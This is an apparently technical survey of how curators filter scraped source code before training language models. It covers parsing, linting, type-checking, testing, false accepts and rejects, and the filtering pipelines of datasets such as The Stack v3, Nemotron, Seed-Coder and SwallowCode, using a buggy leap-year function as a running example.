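# Filtering scraped code by running, type-checking and testing it before training

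## What scraped code is and what a filter has to decide

Large language models learn to write software mostly from programs that people have already written. Scraped code is source code that the companies and research groups behind these models copy in bulk from public repositories, chiefly on GitHub, and from websites, and turn into training text. Few of the people who wrote it had training in mind. A public repository may hold a well-kept library, a student's homework, an abandoned experiment or a script that stopped working years ago, and a reader often can't tell which from the file alone.

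Curators, the people who assemble training data, use filters, which are automatic rules that keep or discard a program before training. Some faults are easy to filter out, such as a missing bracket, which a parser can detect in milliseconds. A program with a subtle bug is much harder to filter out because it still parses, runs and gives the right output on most inputs. It is an open question whether automatic checks can reliably keep such programs out of training data. It is also an open question whether models trained on the remaining code are better as a result.

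### Where scraped code enters training

Scraped code reaches a model at three stages, and its form changes from one to the next.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, made up of whole files. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical case. Code made up a little over 35% of the 23.8 trillion tokens on which the company pretrained Beam, a model for coding and agent work. The company removed auto-generated files, bundled copies of other people's libraries, hexadecimal dumps, and files with too few letters or overlong lines. These rules concern how a file looks, and applying them doesn't require running any code. Some curators keep a repository's files together. The recipe in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) puts the README first, then orders the code files so that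 each is near the files it imports. The model then sees related files together, but still only as text. Jain (2026), in *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents*, points out that pretraining data rarely includes what happened when somebody ran the code, such as test outputs or crash reports.

Fine-tuning comes next and uses far less data, chosen to fit a particular job. Each example is now only a single function, or a problem statement paired with a solution. *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a code-completion model for Pharo, a little-used programming language. The model was pretrained on Pharo methods to learn the syntax and structure, then fine-tuned on a second dataset that resembled realistic completion requests. Unlike a bare file, a problem-solution pair lets a curator check the code against a stated problem. Reflection AI did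 this for contest problems in an intermediate phase that it calls midtraining. Its engineers ran solutions against a problem's tests where those existed. If a problem had only reference solutions, they built tests from cases on which several solutions agreed, then checked that trusted solutions passed the new tests and known-bad ones failed.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes programs, and training pushes it towards those that earn a reward, which is based on tests. For Beam's contest problems, the reward was 1 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning also uses scraped code in repository tasks, which curators build from a real repository, a reported issue and the tests from the change that fixed the issue. The developers' change is the reference fix. Reflection AI's engineers required the tests to fail before the reference fix and pass after it.

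The harm a wrong program does probably depends on the training stage. In pretraining, it is one text among billions. In fine-tuning, it is presented as the right answer to a stated problem, and the model learns to imitate it. In reinforcement learning, the danger lies in the tests rather than the program, because a test that misses a bug rewards every attempt that contains it.

There is some evidence that defects in training data carry over into generated code. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 114 papers in *Bridging Generation and Training* and traced recurring links between the two. They illustrate one with `urllib2`, a Python 2 module that Python 3 dropped. It appears in a training example about the weather and again in generated code that fetches stock prices. But they note that few studies change one property of the data while holding the model and everything else fixed, so the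 size of the effect is much less certain than its existence.

### Right or wrong relative to what

Here is a short Python function of the kind that any large scrape contains.

```python
def is_leap(year: int) -> bool:
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The function takes a whole number and returns true if it is divisible by four. As a leap-year test, it is correct for every year from 1901 to 2099. It is wrong for 1900 and 2100 because the Gregorian calendar skips the leap day in century years that aren't divisible by 400. The function doesn't check for this exception, and it gets 2000 right only because 2000 is divisible by 400. In any 400 consecutive years, it is wrong for exactly three.

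Whether the function is wrong depends on its specification, meaning a statement, in words or formal notation, of what the program should do. The same code is correct for a historian converting Julian dates, because the older Julian calendar has a leap year every four years without exception. It is also correct for a parking meter that will be scrapped long before 2100. The textbook chapter *Contracts and Assertions* makes the general point that software correctness is rarely absolute and has to be judged relative to something else.

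Benabdelali, Labed Jilani and colleagues (2018) define correctness relative to a specification, which they treat as a set of pairs matching each input with its acceptable outputs. A program is correct if, for every input the specification covers, it finishes and returns an acceptable output. So `is_leap` is correct with respect to "Gregorian leap years from 1901 to 2099" but incorrect with respect to "Gregorian leap years". *Meanings as programs* (Meyer and Weber, 2025) defines correctness using only the subset relation between sets.

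A written specification can fail to capture what the user wants. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) distinguishes the set of programs a user would accept from the set that satisfies the user's written specification. In its formal set-up, the second set contains the first and may be larger. For example, if a user wants a Gregorian leap-year check but writes "return true for years divisible by four", `is_leap` meets the specification but is the wrong program.

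Most scraped files come with no specification. *The Stack v3*, Hugging Face's public corpus of GitHub code, lists each file's path, size, programming language, licences and near-duplicates, among other things, but no field records what the program should do. A curator can sometimes guess this from a function's name, a comment or the README. The guess seems easy for `is_leap`, but only the author may know what a function called `normalize` or `process_batch` in a billing system is meant to do.

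The language version may also be missing from a scraped file. A script that imports `urllib2` may have worked perfectly in 2009 but crashes immediately under Python 3. Whether a filter should discard it depends on which Python version the curator is targeting.

### The ladder of checks

Without specifications, curators fall back on checks that need less information. The five common ones are listed here from weakest to strongest, with what passing each one shows.

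1. **Parse:** the text is grammatical in its programming language.
2. **Lint:** the code contains none of the style breaches and suspicious patterns on the linter's list.
3. **Type-check:** the kinds of value that the code passes around fit together, as far as the checker can work them out.
4. **Run:** the program started and finished without an error, once, on one machine (a smoke test).
5. **Test:** the program gave the expected output on the inputs that somebody tried.

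Parsing, linting and type-checking are static checks, which read the code without running it. They take little compute, and curators often apply them loosely. For example, the data pipeline in *RepoShapley* (2026), a study of code completion, parses a sample of up to 20 Python files per repository and drops the repository if fewer than 70% of those files parse. Some unparsable files will get through, which the researchers presumably accepted for the sake of speed.

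The ladder ranks the checks by how much a pass reveals about behaviour. The order is rough, because a program can pass a higher check and fail a lower one. A badly formatted program fails the linter but may pass all its tests, and a type-checker can catch an error in a branch that a single run never reaches. Testing, the last check, reveals much more than the other four because it alone compares the program's output with an expected one.

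`is_leap` parses. A linter might flag the missing docstring but not the arithmetic, and a type-checker confirms that the function takes an integer and returns a boolean. Running the file only defines the function, because Python doesn't execute the body until something calls it. Calling it with 2024 gives the right answer. Catching the bug then depends on the tests, and most people writing them in a hurry would try something like 2023 and 2024. Ten years drawn at random from a 400-year cycle would miss the bug about 93% of the time, but a tester who knows the century rule can catch it with one input, 1900.

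Passing a test suite is evidence only about the inputs the tests use. The field often treats tests as the definition of success. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025), for example, defines correctness as adherence to a specification, then treats running tests as the way to verify it. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) replaced human commits in open-source projects with versions that a language model wrote, ran the projects' own test suites, and then read all 212 commits by hand. It concluded that a high pass rate doesn't guarantee correct code. One recurring fault was the partial fix, in which the model made a repair at only some of the places in a function that needed it.

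A formal proof is a stronger check than testing because it covers every input, but someone must first write the specification in formal notation. Jain describes such specifications as precise, expensive and a job for specialists. Almost no scraped code comes with one.

### False accepts and false rejects

A filter makes a yes-or-no decision about a program that is, relative to some specification, right or wrong. That leaves two ways to err.

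| | The filter keeps it | The filter discards it |
|---|---|---|
| **The program is correct** | Right decision | **False reject**, e.g. a correct leap-year function in a file that needs a package missing from the curator's machine |
| **The program is wrong** | **False accept**, e.g. `year % 4 == 0` after tests on 2023 and 2024 only | Right decision |

Many papers call a false accept a false positive and a false reject a false negative. But people who build bug-finding tools usually count a warning as the positive result, so for them a false positive is an alarm about correct code. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), a study of automatic test generation, uses the term "false alarms" for tests that fail correct code, and reports them next to the number of bugs caught. Reporting both is good practice because a stricter filter usually catches more bugs but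 also rejects more correct code.

A wrong test can make a filter keep faulty code and reject correct code. Suppose that whoever writes the tests for `is_leap` also believes that every fourth year is a leap year, and includes a check that 2100 is one. The faulty function passes and a correct one fails. Filtering by tests therefore requires deciding what the right output is, which testers call the oracle problem.

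Reflection AI's checks on its repository tasks correspond closely to the table, except that they audit the tests instead of the programs. One automated judge looks for false accepts by trying to write incomplete or incorrect solutions that still pass the tests. Another looks for false rejects, where practical by building a different solution that fits the task description and showing that it fails the tests. The company discarded tasks that failed these audits.

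The supply of good code is limited, so each correct file that a filter rejects deprives the model of fresh pretraining text. A curator who needs a fixed number of code tokens then has to repeat the remaining files more often. Beam's pretraining already went through its unique code tokens 2.3 times on average to fill the planned share.

### What "reliably" would have to mean

A reliable filter keeps only a small share of the wrong programs (false accepts) and discards only a small share of the correct ones (false rejects). Either error is easy to avoid alone, by discarding everything or by keeping everything. The share of wrong programs in the filtered data also depends on their share in the original data.

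The error rates have to be low because there are so many files to judge. The Stack v3 covers 224 million repositories and 43.9 billion file entries. Hugging Face provides no content for 28.3 billion of these, mostly because they are binary, too large or in no recognisable language. That leaves about 15.6 billion entries, many of them copies of one another. A filter that judged one in a thousand wrongly would make more than 15 million mistakes. There are too many decisions to review by hand, and each check must also use little compute. This favours the checks at the bottom of the ladder, which `is_leap` passes every time.

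Some files have no tests, even in widely used projects. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* had to leave the file-transfer server Vsftpd out of the testing part of its experiment because Vsftpd has no test suite. A test-based filter can't judge such files, but the curator must still keep or discard them. Keeping them all would let subtle bugs into the training data, while discarding them all would remove a great deal of correct code and skew the data towards projects whose authors write tests.

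The remaining option is to write the missing tests, by hand or with a language model, which requires someone to know the right output for each input. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (2026) notes that a person judging a single piece of generated code in practical use often can't easily work out the right output, so they can trust only the specification. A curator with an untested scraped file usually has no specification either.

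## What large code datasets check before training

Curators of large pretraining datasets remove code under restrictive licences, duplicates, and files that don't look like ordinary source code. Some also parse the files, and one team used a compiler in 2024. Curators mostly don't try to judge whether a program is correct, and none of the teams behind the datasets below describes running scraped files before pretraining.

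### The Stack v3

Hugging Face published The Stack v3 in July 2026. The team listed every repository in GH Archive, a log of public activity on GitHub, or Software Heritage, an archive of source code. It downloaded one snapshot of each repository's default branch, without the history, and finished on 7 August 2025. It included forks (copies of a repository under another account) only if they had at least five stars, which are GitHub's bookmarks and a rough measure of popularity. The full corpus is 113.7 terabytes in 770 languages, compared with 67.5 terabytes for the raw corpus of The Stack v2 (2024). The training set is 15.9 terabytes in 713 languages, or about 4.9 trillion tokens.

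The licence step runs ScanCode on files likely to contain licence text, such as `LICENSE` and `README`, and applies the result to every file in the same part of the repository. It removes files under non-permissive licences and keeps files with no detected licence.

To remove near-copies, the software breaks each file into overlapping runs of five tokens. The similarity of two files is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in the two together, or |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, where A and B are the files' sets of runs. Comparing billions of files pair by pair would take far too long, so the software computes a short signature for each file (a technique called MinHash) and uses an index to find likely pairs. It groups files with an estimated similarity of at least 0.7 into clusters and keeps one file from each, preferring the file whose repository has the most stars, then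 the most forks, then a permissive licence, then the earliest creation date.

This step matters for subtle bugs because a faulty file and its corrected version are near-copies. Suppose a date library of 1,000 tokens contains `is_leap`, and the maintainer adds the century rule, which takes about 14 more tokens. The old and new files have a similarity of about 0.98. If both exist in different repositories, they land in the same cluster, and only the file from the more popular repository is kept. That will often be the corrected one, since popular projects tend to have active maintainers. But the ranking doesn't consider which version is correct, so a corrected fork of a famous abandoned project is dropped and the faulty original is kept.

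The training set then goes through quality rules taken, with small changes, from StarCoder2, a family of code models trained on The Stack v2. The main rules discard a file if:

- letters make up less than 25% of its characters;
- its lines average more than 100 characters, or any line exceeds 1,000 (data and markup formats are exempt);
- its first five lines contain a marker left by a code generator;
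- it contains a large block of encoded data, such as an image written out as text.

Other rules cap the length of data files and the total volume of HTML, XML, JSON and JavaScript. No step parses, compiles or runs the code.

The rules sensibly target files such as tables of numbers and machine-compressed scripts, but they can't detect the bug in `is_leap`. Letters make up about 55% of the characters in the faulty function and about 45% in the correct version, which adds the tests for 100 and 400. Both versions pass easily, and the faulty one scores slightly better on this measure.

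Filtering errors can also go unnoticed for years. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a news article on the release, the team building v3 found that a bug had made The Stack v2 discard more files than intended.

### NVIDIA's releases and OpenCoder's rules

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Pretraining-Code-v3, also from 2026, adds 146 million files to two earlier releases. Each row gives a commit, a file path and a language, and users fetch the code themselves. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the report on the model NVIDIA trained with the dataset, covers the update in one sentence, which gives its size (173 billion tokens) and cut-off date (30 September 2025). NVIDIA presumably used the procedure it described for the earlier releases.

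*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes the filtering of the first release. Engineers removed files by licence, removed exact and near copies, measured properties of each file, and filtered on those measurements with rules from OpenCoder, an open code model whose developers published their data recipe. NVIDIA found the rules effective at removing files that are "less valuable or even detrimental" for pretraining. The second release, described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), went through the same pipeline.

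OpenCoder's developers wrote more than 130 filtering rules by hand and gave them different weights. Most concern the form of a file, though one of the Python rules checks whether the file parses. Other teams have reused the full set. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes a pretraining corpus that combines its developers' own GitHub crawl with NVIDIA's first release, both filtered through OpenCoder's pipeline. The developers call this "lightweight model-based assessment", although NVIDIA and others describe the method as hand-written heuristics. Reusing the rules saves work, but any blind spot in them then affects several corpora.

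NVIDIA also publishes a curation tool with similar rules. Its code filters measure the ratio of comments to code, the number of lines, the share of letters, and the number of characters per token. By default, the line filter requires at least 10 lines, so a file containing only `is_leap` would fail, as would a file containing only the correct version.

NVIDIA documents stricter checks for code written by models than for code written by people. Its engineers had a language model write questions and answers based on scraped snippets, and discarded some of the results using rules such as whether the Python parsed. For the second release, they had a model rewrite all the raw Python in the corpus, using prompts from the makers of SwallowCode, a dataset of cleaned-up Python. They then checked each rewritten file for syntax errors and used the linter Pylint to see whether its quality had improved.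 Neither check tests whether the new file behaves like the old one, so a rewrite could fix the bug in `is_leap`, keep it, or introduce a new one. The engineers also had the model translate the Python files into C++, but they do not describe compiling the result.

NVIDIA found that training on the rewritten Python and the translated C++ improved the model's code generation. That is a good reason to use them, but a fair number of the files could still be faulty despite the average gain.

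### Scores from a language model

Writing rules by hand is slow, and experts disagree about them. ByteDance's *Seed-Coder* (2025) gives the example of a class template with long comments, which some curators would keep because the comments explain the code and others would drop because it contains little code. ByteDance instead used a model to choose which code to keep.

ByteDance's engineers first removed copies and non-code files, then discarded every file in which a parser such as Tree-sitter found a syntax error. These steps cut the data by about 98%. ByteDance gives no separate figure for syntax errors, but copies probably account for most of the reduction. The engineers then had a large model, DeepSeek-V2-Chat, rate 222,066 files in common languages from 0 to 10 for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability. They trained a much smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to predict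 these ratings, scored the whole collection with it, and dropped roughly the lowest-scoring 10%. About a trillion tokens in 89 languages remained.

Only one of the 15 criteria in the rating instructions, "absence of syntax or logical errors", is about correctness. Most of the others concern comments, naming, formatting and structure. The small model then gives each file a single score covering all the criteria. On 1,178 test files, its ratings differed from the large model's by 0.91 points on average. This figure measures how closely the two models agree, but doesn't show how often the large model notices logical errors.

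ByteDance gives the example of a Python function that should report how cold or hot a temperature is. Its docstring lists every category, and its conditions are neatly ordered. But the condition for "Freezing" requires the temperature to be both below 0 and above 1, which is impossible, and temperatures from 11 to 20 produce "Very Cold" instead of "Cold", as the docstring specifies. ByteDance presents the function as evidence that experts' rules of thumb miss such faults. A scorer that mostly rewards comments and structure would probably miss them too.

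There is some direct evidence that a text's appearance affects the scores models give it. In ByteDance's ratings of code-related web pages, online shops and documentation sites consistently scored higher because of their standard formatting, while forums scored lower despite containing valuable material, and the team had to correct for this. NVIDIA had a similar problem with ordinary web text. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes quality classifiers that gave high scores to uninformative translated pages, including advertisements. Removing such pages cut the dataset's tokens by about 10.6% and slightly improved benchmark results.

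Stack-Edu (2025), a subset of The Stack v2, also uses a classifier to select files for their educational value. A tutorial with helpful comments could score well even if it wrongly says that every fourth year is a leap year.

*Every Sample Matters* (2025), Ant Group's paper on the data for its code model Ling-Coder-Lite, describes a filter that comes closer to checking what the code does, using the accompanying comment as a rough specification. For 25,600 pairs of code and comment, a large model explained the code line by line, summarised it in a sentence, and decided whether the comment agreed with the summary. The team then trained a small model on these verdicts and used it to discard mismatched pairs from a much larger set. On held-out pairs, the small model had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.92, measured against the large model's verdicts. The filter can still keep wrong code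 if the comment describes the same mistake, as when an `is_leap` function and its comment both treat every year divisible by four as a leap year.

### Approval by a trial run

Ant Group's team also judged data by its effect on a model. The team first filtered source code with StarCoder's rules and some additional ones, such as dropping files that are more than 60% web or IP addresses. Rule checks, a language model and human reviewers then contributed to a quality score, and data that scored below a threshold (85 out of 100, for example) went back for reprocessing.

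If a new dataset passed, the team tested it by training on it. They trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter model from the same checkpoint and on the same number of tokens, such as 50 billion. One copy continued with the existing data, and the other trained on an equal mix of the existing data and the new dataset. The team approved the new dataset only if the second copy did better on a range of coding benchmarks.

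This is the only check in the survey that measures whether the data helps, which is what a curator ultimately cares about. It gives one result for a whole dataset, so a good collection can pass with wrong programs in it. A small model may also react differently to faulty code than a large one. Trial runs also take a lot of computing time. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (Xing, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used 560 hours on A100 graphics processors to train a model of this size on 100 billion tokens. Two runs of 50 billion tokens would take about as long, which is practical for checking a dataset but not a single file.

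Xing and colleagues tried to apply the idea to single samples. They took one training step on a sample and measured how much the model's loss fell on a validation set of coding tasks. Training on samples with high scores improved benchmark results. These samples differed significantly from those favoured by language-model ratings or by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Which samples were useful also varied by programming task. So quality ratings may be a weak guide even to usefulness. Usefulness also differs from correctness, because a file with one wrong branch can still teach a model a great deal about a library.

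### Why the checks stay on the surface

Judging whether code is correct requires a specification, which most scraped files lack, so curators rely on measures such as line length that need only the file itself. They hope that careful authors write code that is both tidy and correct. This is probably true for gross failures, since a file full of encoded data or broken syntax rarely contains a good program. But subtle bugs sit in otherwise normal code, and the right and wrong versions of a file may differ by a dozen characters in several thousand, so any measure averaged over the whole file will give the two almost the same score.

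Parsing and compiling check code a little more thoroughly. DeepSeek-Coder (2024), an open code model, used a compiler, a quality model and rules similar to StarCoder's to screen its training data. Depending on the language, a compiler can catch undefined names or mismatched types that a parser ignores, but it would still accept a leap-year function with the wrong rule. The newer datasets in this section don't seem to have kept the compiler step.

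Surface measures may also be becoming less useful to curators. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* points out that a 2025 crawl of GitHub contains a substantial amount of code that AI models wrote or helped to write. Such code usually has consistent formatting, sensible names and plenty of comments whether or not it works, so tidiness may be a weaker sign of a careful author.

The usual explanation for not running code is the computing time it would take. Xing and colleagues decided against scoring each training sample by running the model's answers to coding problems, because it would mean "executing billions of programs". At one second each, running The Stack v3's roughly 15.6 billion entries with content would take about 500 years of processor time. Spread over 100,000 processors, that is under two days, which a large AI company could manage. Preparing the code to run is harder. Many files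 need particular packages, a database or the rest of their repository, and others, like `is_leap`, do nothing until something calls them. Projects that do run scraped functions, such as UnitCoder and MultiPL-T, first have to obtain tests for them.

### The case for light filtering

Pretraining arguably doesn't need correct programs. The model is learning syntax, idioms, library names and how people organise projects, and a script that crashes on its last line still teaches most of that. Strict filters would also remove a disproportionate share of scientific scripts that need unusual data, old code for old systems, and code in small languages with poor tools, all of which users may well ask about.

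Several teams start with broad data and become more selective later. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 15 trillion tokens chosen mainly for diversity, then on 5 trillion chosen mainly for quality. Ant Group's team cut raw source code from 94% of the code data in its first stage of continued training to 75% in the second and 40% in the last, while raising the share of synthetic data from 1% to 50%. The team saved a stricter selection of about 95 billion tokens for the last stage, using measures that included a syntax check, comment ratio, a classifier's score and the repository's stars. ByteDance dropped only a tenth of its files at the scoring stage to balance quality with diversity.

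The argument is strongest for errors that correct examples outnumber. A model trained on a thousand files with the correct leap-year rule will probably still learn it despite a few hundred copies of `year % 4 == 0`. The argument is weaker when the wrong version is more common, or when a library is so rare that the training data contains only a handful of examples, because adding more data doesn't help much in those cases. None of the teams appears to have measured how many wrong programs its filters let through.

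### What later versions reveal

Curators can use a file's version history to find evidence of errors without running the code. If a developer later changed a file to fix a bug, the earlier version was probably wrong. Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) compared The Stack v2 with the version history of open-source projects and found that 17% of the code versions in the dataset had newer versions, some of which fixed known bugs and security vulnerabilities.

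The 17% is not an error rate, because developers also change files to add features, rename things or keep up with a library, and many of the older versions were fine when they were written. A file that nobody has changed may be correct, but it may also be abandoned or contain bugs that nobody has found. The study does show that a pretraining dataset can contain code that its own maintainers have already rejected. A curator can replace these files with their newer versions instead of discarding them.

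The Stack v3 partly avoids outdated code by taking each repository as it stood at the time of the crawl. But it misses later fixes, and an old copy of a library pasted into another project stays old. The dataset doesn't include commit history, but it records the exact commit for each repository, so a curator could look up later changes. ByteDance collected 74 million commits from 140,000 well-maintained repositories and trained Seed-Coder to predict each change from the commit message and the earlier code. A bug fix then becomes a training example that pairs the faulty code with its replacement.

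### The checks side by side

| Dataset or model's code data | Year | Main checks before pretraining | Parsed or compiled? | Scraped code run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack v3 | 2026 | Licences, near-copies, StarCoder2's rules | No | No |
| Nemotron-Pretraining-Code-v3 | 2026 | Presumably as in v1 and v2 | Not described | Not described |
| *daVinci-LLM* | 2026 | Near-copies, OpenCoder's rules | Python, through OpenCoder's rules | No |
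| Nemotron-Pretraining-Code-v1 and v2 | 2025 | Licences, near-copies, OpenCoder's rules | Python, presumably through OpenCoder's rules; also model-written Python | No |
| *Seed-Coder* | 2025 | Near-copies, syntax, model score | Parsed | No |
| Ling-Coder-Lite | 2025 | Extended StarCoder rules, quality scores, trial training run | Parsed, for a selected subset | No |
| Stack-Edu | 2025 | Classifier score for educational value | No | No |
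| OpenCoder | 2024 | More than 130 weighted rules | Python parsed | No |
| *The Stack v2* | 2024 | Licences, near-copies, StarCoder2's rules | No | No |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 2024 | StarCoder-style rules, compiler, quality model | Compiled | No |

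## What parsers, linters and type-checkers catch

Most of the teams described so far went no further than parsing, and they rarely measured what it achieved. The best evidence on parsing and linting comes from SwallowCode, a Python dataset of 16.1 billion tokens that Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) built from The Stack v2 in stages. After each stage they trained a copy of the same model on the result, so their paper, *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, shows roughly what each filter contributed. For type-checking, the best evidence is older and comes from software engineers who wanted to know whether type annotations were worth the effort.

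### Parsing

Python's built-in `compile()` function parses a file and translates it into instructions for the interpreter, without executing them. It rejects files with missing brackets, inconsistent indentation or a `return` outside any function. It doesn't check that names exist, so a file that calls an undefined function will compile.

Fujii and colleagues ran Python 3.10's `compile()` on about 41 million samples and kept about 37 million, a cut of 9.7%, which is high for published code. Many of the rejected files probably failed because they were written for Python 2. For example, `print "hello"` was valid in Python 2 but is a syntax error in Python 3. If a curator wants Python 2 code, these files are false rejects. On a recent crawl, the check will also reject code that uses syntax newer than Python 3.10, such as the `type` statement added in Python 3.12.

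The same Python 2 script can pass one team's syntax check and fail another's, depending on the parser. The Tree-sitter parser, which ByteDance used for Seed-Coder, was built for text editors, where code is often half-finished, and its Python grammar accepts both the old `print` statement and the new function.

Other outdated code passes both. The weather example in the review by He and colleagues uses the Python 2 module `urllib2` and writes a web address as an f-string, which Python introduced in version 3.6. No version of Python can run that code as written, but `compile()` accepts it.

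Syntax checks may remove less as AI tools write more of the code on GitHub. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) ran GitHub's analyser CodeQL on 7,696 public files that it attributed to AI tools, and found syntax errors in 1.5% of them. The files were in three languages, so the figure isn't directly comparable with SwallowCode's 9.7%, but the gap is large.

### Linting

Pylint, the linter used for SwallowCode, parses a file, works out which names each part of it defines, and applies a long list of rules. Some rules catch real faults, such as a variable that nothing defines or a call with too many arguments. Others concern naming, layout and documentation. By default, pylint combines the results into a score:

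score = 10 − 10 × (5*E* + *W* + *R* + *C*) / *S*

Here *E* is the number of errors, *W* warnings, *R* suggestions for restructuring, *C* breaches of convention and *S* statements in the file. The score can't fall below zero.

Fujii and colleagues dropped every file that scored below 7.0, which cut the remaining 36.7 million samples to 24.1 million. A file passes if 5*E* + *W* + *R* + *C* is at most 0.3 times *S*. Because the score measures the density of complaints, a file of 100 statements can contain six errors, such as six uses of undefined variables, and still pass if it has no other faults, even though one error is enough to break a program. A file of three statements fails with a single unused import, which lowers its score to 6.7.

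The researchers switched off nine pylint rules. One reports imports that pylint can't find, and would have penalised files for using packages missing from the researchers' machines. The others include rules about long lines, missing docstrings, unconventional names and import order. Switching off these style rules was sensible, because they would have discarded a lot of working code over matters of taste. But switching off the import rule also lets through files that import libraries that don't exist.

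They also multiplied each score by the share of the file's tokens that are not comments, to remove text files with a Python extension. Since a whole comment counts as one token and a line of code usually contains several, the penalty is small for most programs. However, a heavily commented file that scored just above the threshold of 7 can still fall below it.

Nobody appears to have checked how many of the 12.6 million files the linter removed were correct. Many probably were, because most of pylint's rules don't concern how the code behaves.

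### What the filters were worth

Fujii and colleagues measured the effect of each stage by continuing the pretraining of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on about 50 billion tokens. Eight billion of these were the Python code under study. The rest, mostly Japanese and English text, was the same in every run. They tested the resulting models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and on HumanEval+, which has the same problems with about 80 times as many tests. The table gives pass@1, the share of problems solved with a single attempt, at the end of training.

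| Python data used in training | Samples left after filtering | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, from The Stack v2 | About 41 million | 36.9% | 31.4% |
| Files that compile | 36.7 million | 37.9% | 31.1% |
| Files that also score 7.0 or more in pylint | 24.1 million | 39.5% | 33.2% |
| The same files, rewritten for style | | 48.6% | 41.1% |
| Rewritten again to be self-contained and efficient | | 54.0% | 48.1% |

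The syntax filter raised the HumanEval score by one point and lowered the HumanEval+ score by 0.3. Adding the linter then raised them by 1.6 and 2.1 points. One point is fewer than two problems, and scores moved by similar amounts between checkpoints of the same run. On the unfiltered data, the HumanEval+ score fell by a point between 10 and 20 billion tokens, then recovered. The linter's benefit looks more reliable than the parser's on HumanEval+, the harder benchmark, because the model trained on linted code was ahead at four of the five checkpoints on both tests. These are single runs, though, and differences this small are weak evidence.

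The experiment also doesn't measure the harm from losing good code. Each run used 8 billion code tokens from a larger pool and never repeated a sample, so throwing away a good file did not hurt the model.

Fujii and colleagues also had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a larger model from Meta, rate the linted files on ten criteria of readability and structure, and dropped those that scored below 6. This added less than one point on either benchmark. It took about 19,500 hours on H100 graphics processors, whereas parsing and linting need only ordinary processors.

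### Rewriting instead of discarding

The much larger gains in the table came from having the same 70-billion-parameter model rewrite the code. In the first pass, the model improved names, added docstrings and type hints, and split up long functions, following Google's Python style guide. This pass added 9.2 points on HumanEval and 7.9 on HumanEval+.

The researchers then examined programs written by models trained on this code. Some imported libraries that didn't exist or called undefined functions, which `compile()` doesn't detect and the linter's threshold lets through. Others used slow algorithms or did nothing useful. In a second pass, the rewriting model made each sample self-contained, replaced slow algorithms and turned trivial snippets into more instructive ones. This pass added another 5.4 and 7.0 points.

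Filtering before rewriting still helped a little. When the researchers applied the first rewriting pass to unfiltered files, the trained model scored 2.1 points lower on HumanEval and 0.4 lower on HumanEval+ than when they filtered first.

Fujii and colleagues don't report running any of the rewritten code. In the second pass, they prompted the model to make sure the code "is free of errors and runs correctly", but no later step checked whether it did. They parsed a random 100,000 samples after each pass and found syntax errors in 0.73% after the first and 0.46% after the second. At the second rate, roughly 90,000 files in a dataset of this size wouldn't parse. They considered it infeasible to find every fault in billions of tokens, and suggested repeating the syntax check after each pass as future work.

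So nobody tested the correctness of the dataset that helped the model most. The rewriting model probably fixed many bugs, but some of the gain may have come from style, because HumanEval consists of small, self-contained functions with docstrings and the second pass produces that kind of code. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, scores instead fell by about 10 points after the first pass. MBPP's tests call functions by names such as `is_Power_Of_Two`, but the model had learned to write names in lower case, so those calls failed. Fujii and colleagues attributed the drop to these unconventional names and excluded the benchmark. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure problem-solving, but a programmer who asks for a specific function name and gets a different one also has code that doesn't work.

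The gain carries over to another model family. Alibaba's open model Qwen2-7B scored 49.6% on HumanEval after training on 20 billion tokens of a mixture whose code came from SwallowCode, compared with 39.3% when the code came from Stack-Edu.

The Swallow Project (2025), which built the dataset, has since released a second version and says that filtering alone was not enough to improve reasoning. It sorted code into three quality levels and found that training on rewritten medium-quality files produced better models than training on top-quality files. If that holds up, a strict quality filter can discard some of the most useful code. For a stronger starting model, Qwen3-8B, the group reports only that the new data didn't lower HumanEval scores.

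### Analysers that look for bugs

A bug-finding analyser uses more elaborate rules than a typical linter. It may follow a value from where a program receives it to where it is used, and report, for example, that text typed by a user reaches a database query unchecked. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *aiXcoder-7B*, describe one of the few pretraining pipelines with such a step. They gathered code from The Stack and from their own crawl of popular repositories, dropped the lowest-scoring 10% of repositories, and removed duplicates. They then deleted files that Tree-sitter couldn't parse within a time limit and files that the analyser SonarQube marked as problematic.

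The pipeline left 3.5 terabytes of code. Jiang and colleagues give no separate count for SonarQube and don't specify how serious a problem had to be before they deleted a file. The threshold matters a lot because SonarQube reports untidy code as well as bugs and security holes. In the CodeQL study, 46.4% of the AI-written files had at least one finding, but findings could be as minor as an unused variable. Deleting every file with a finding would remove almost half of them.

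The finished 7-billion-parameter model solved 54.9% of HumanEval problems, compared with 46.3% for the 15-billion-parameter version of StarCoder2. Jiang and colleagues also changed the training objective and how they grouped files, so the result can't be credited to SonarQube.

### What a type-checker does

A type is a kind of value, such as a whole number, a piece of text or a list. A type error is an operation on a type that doesn't support it, such as adding a number to a piece of text. A type-checker works out the type of each expression from the surrounding code and from annotations, which are notes in the code that state a type. It then checks that every call and operation is valid for those types.

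In Python, annotations are optional, and this is why much of it passes almost unchecked.

```python
def total(price, tax):
    return price + tax

total("5", 1)
```

This program crashes because Python can't add text to a number. Mypy, a widely used type-checker, reports no error because it gives `price` and `tax` the type `Any`, which is compatible with everything, and by default skips the body of a function that has no annotations. With the annotations `price: float, tax: float`, mypy reports the bad call.

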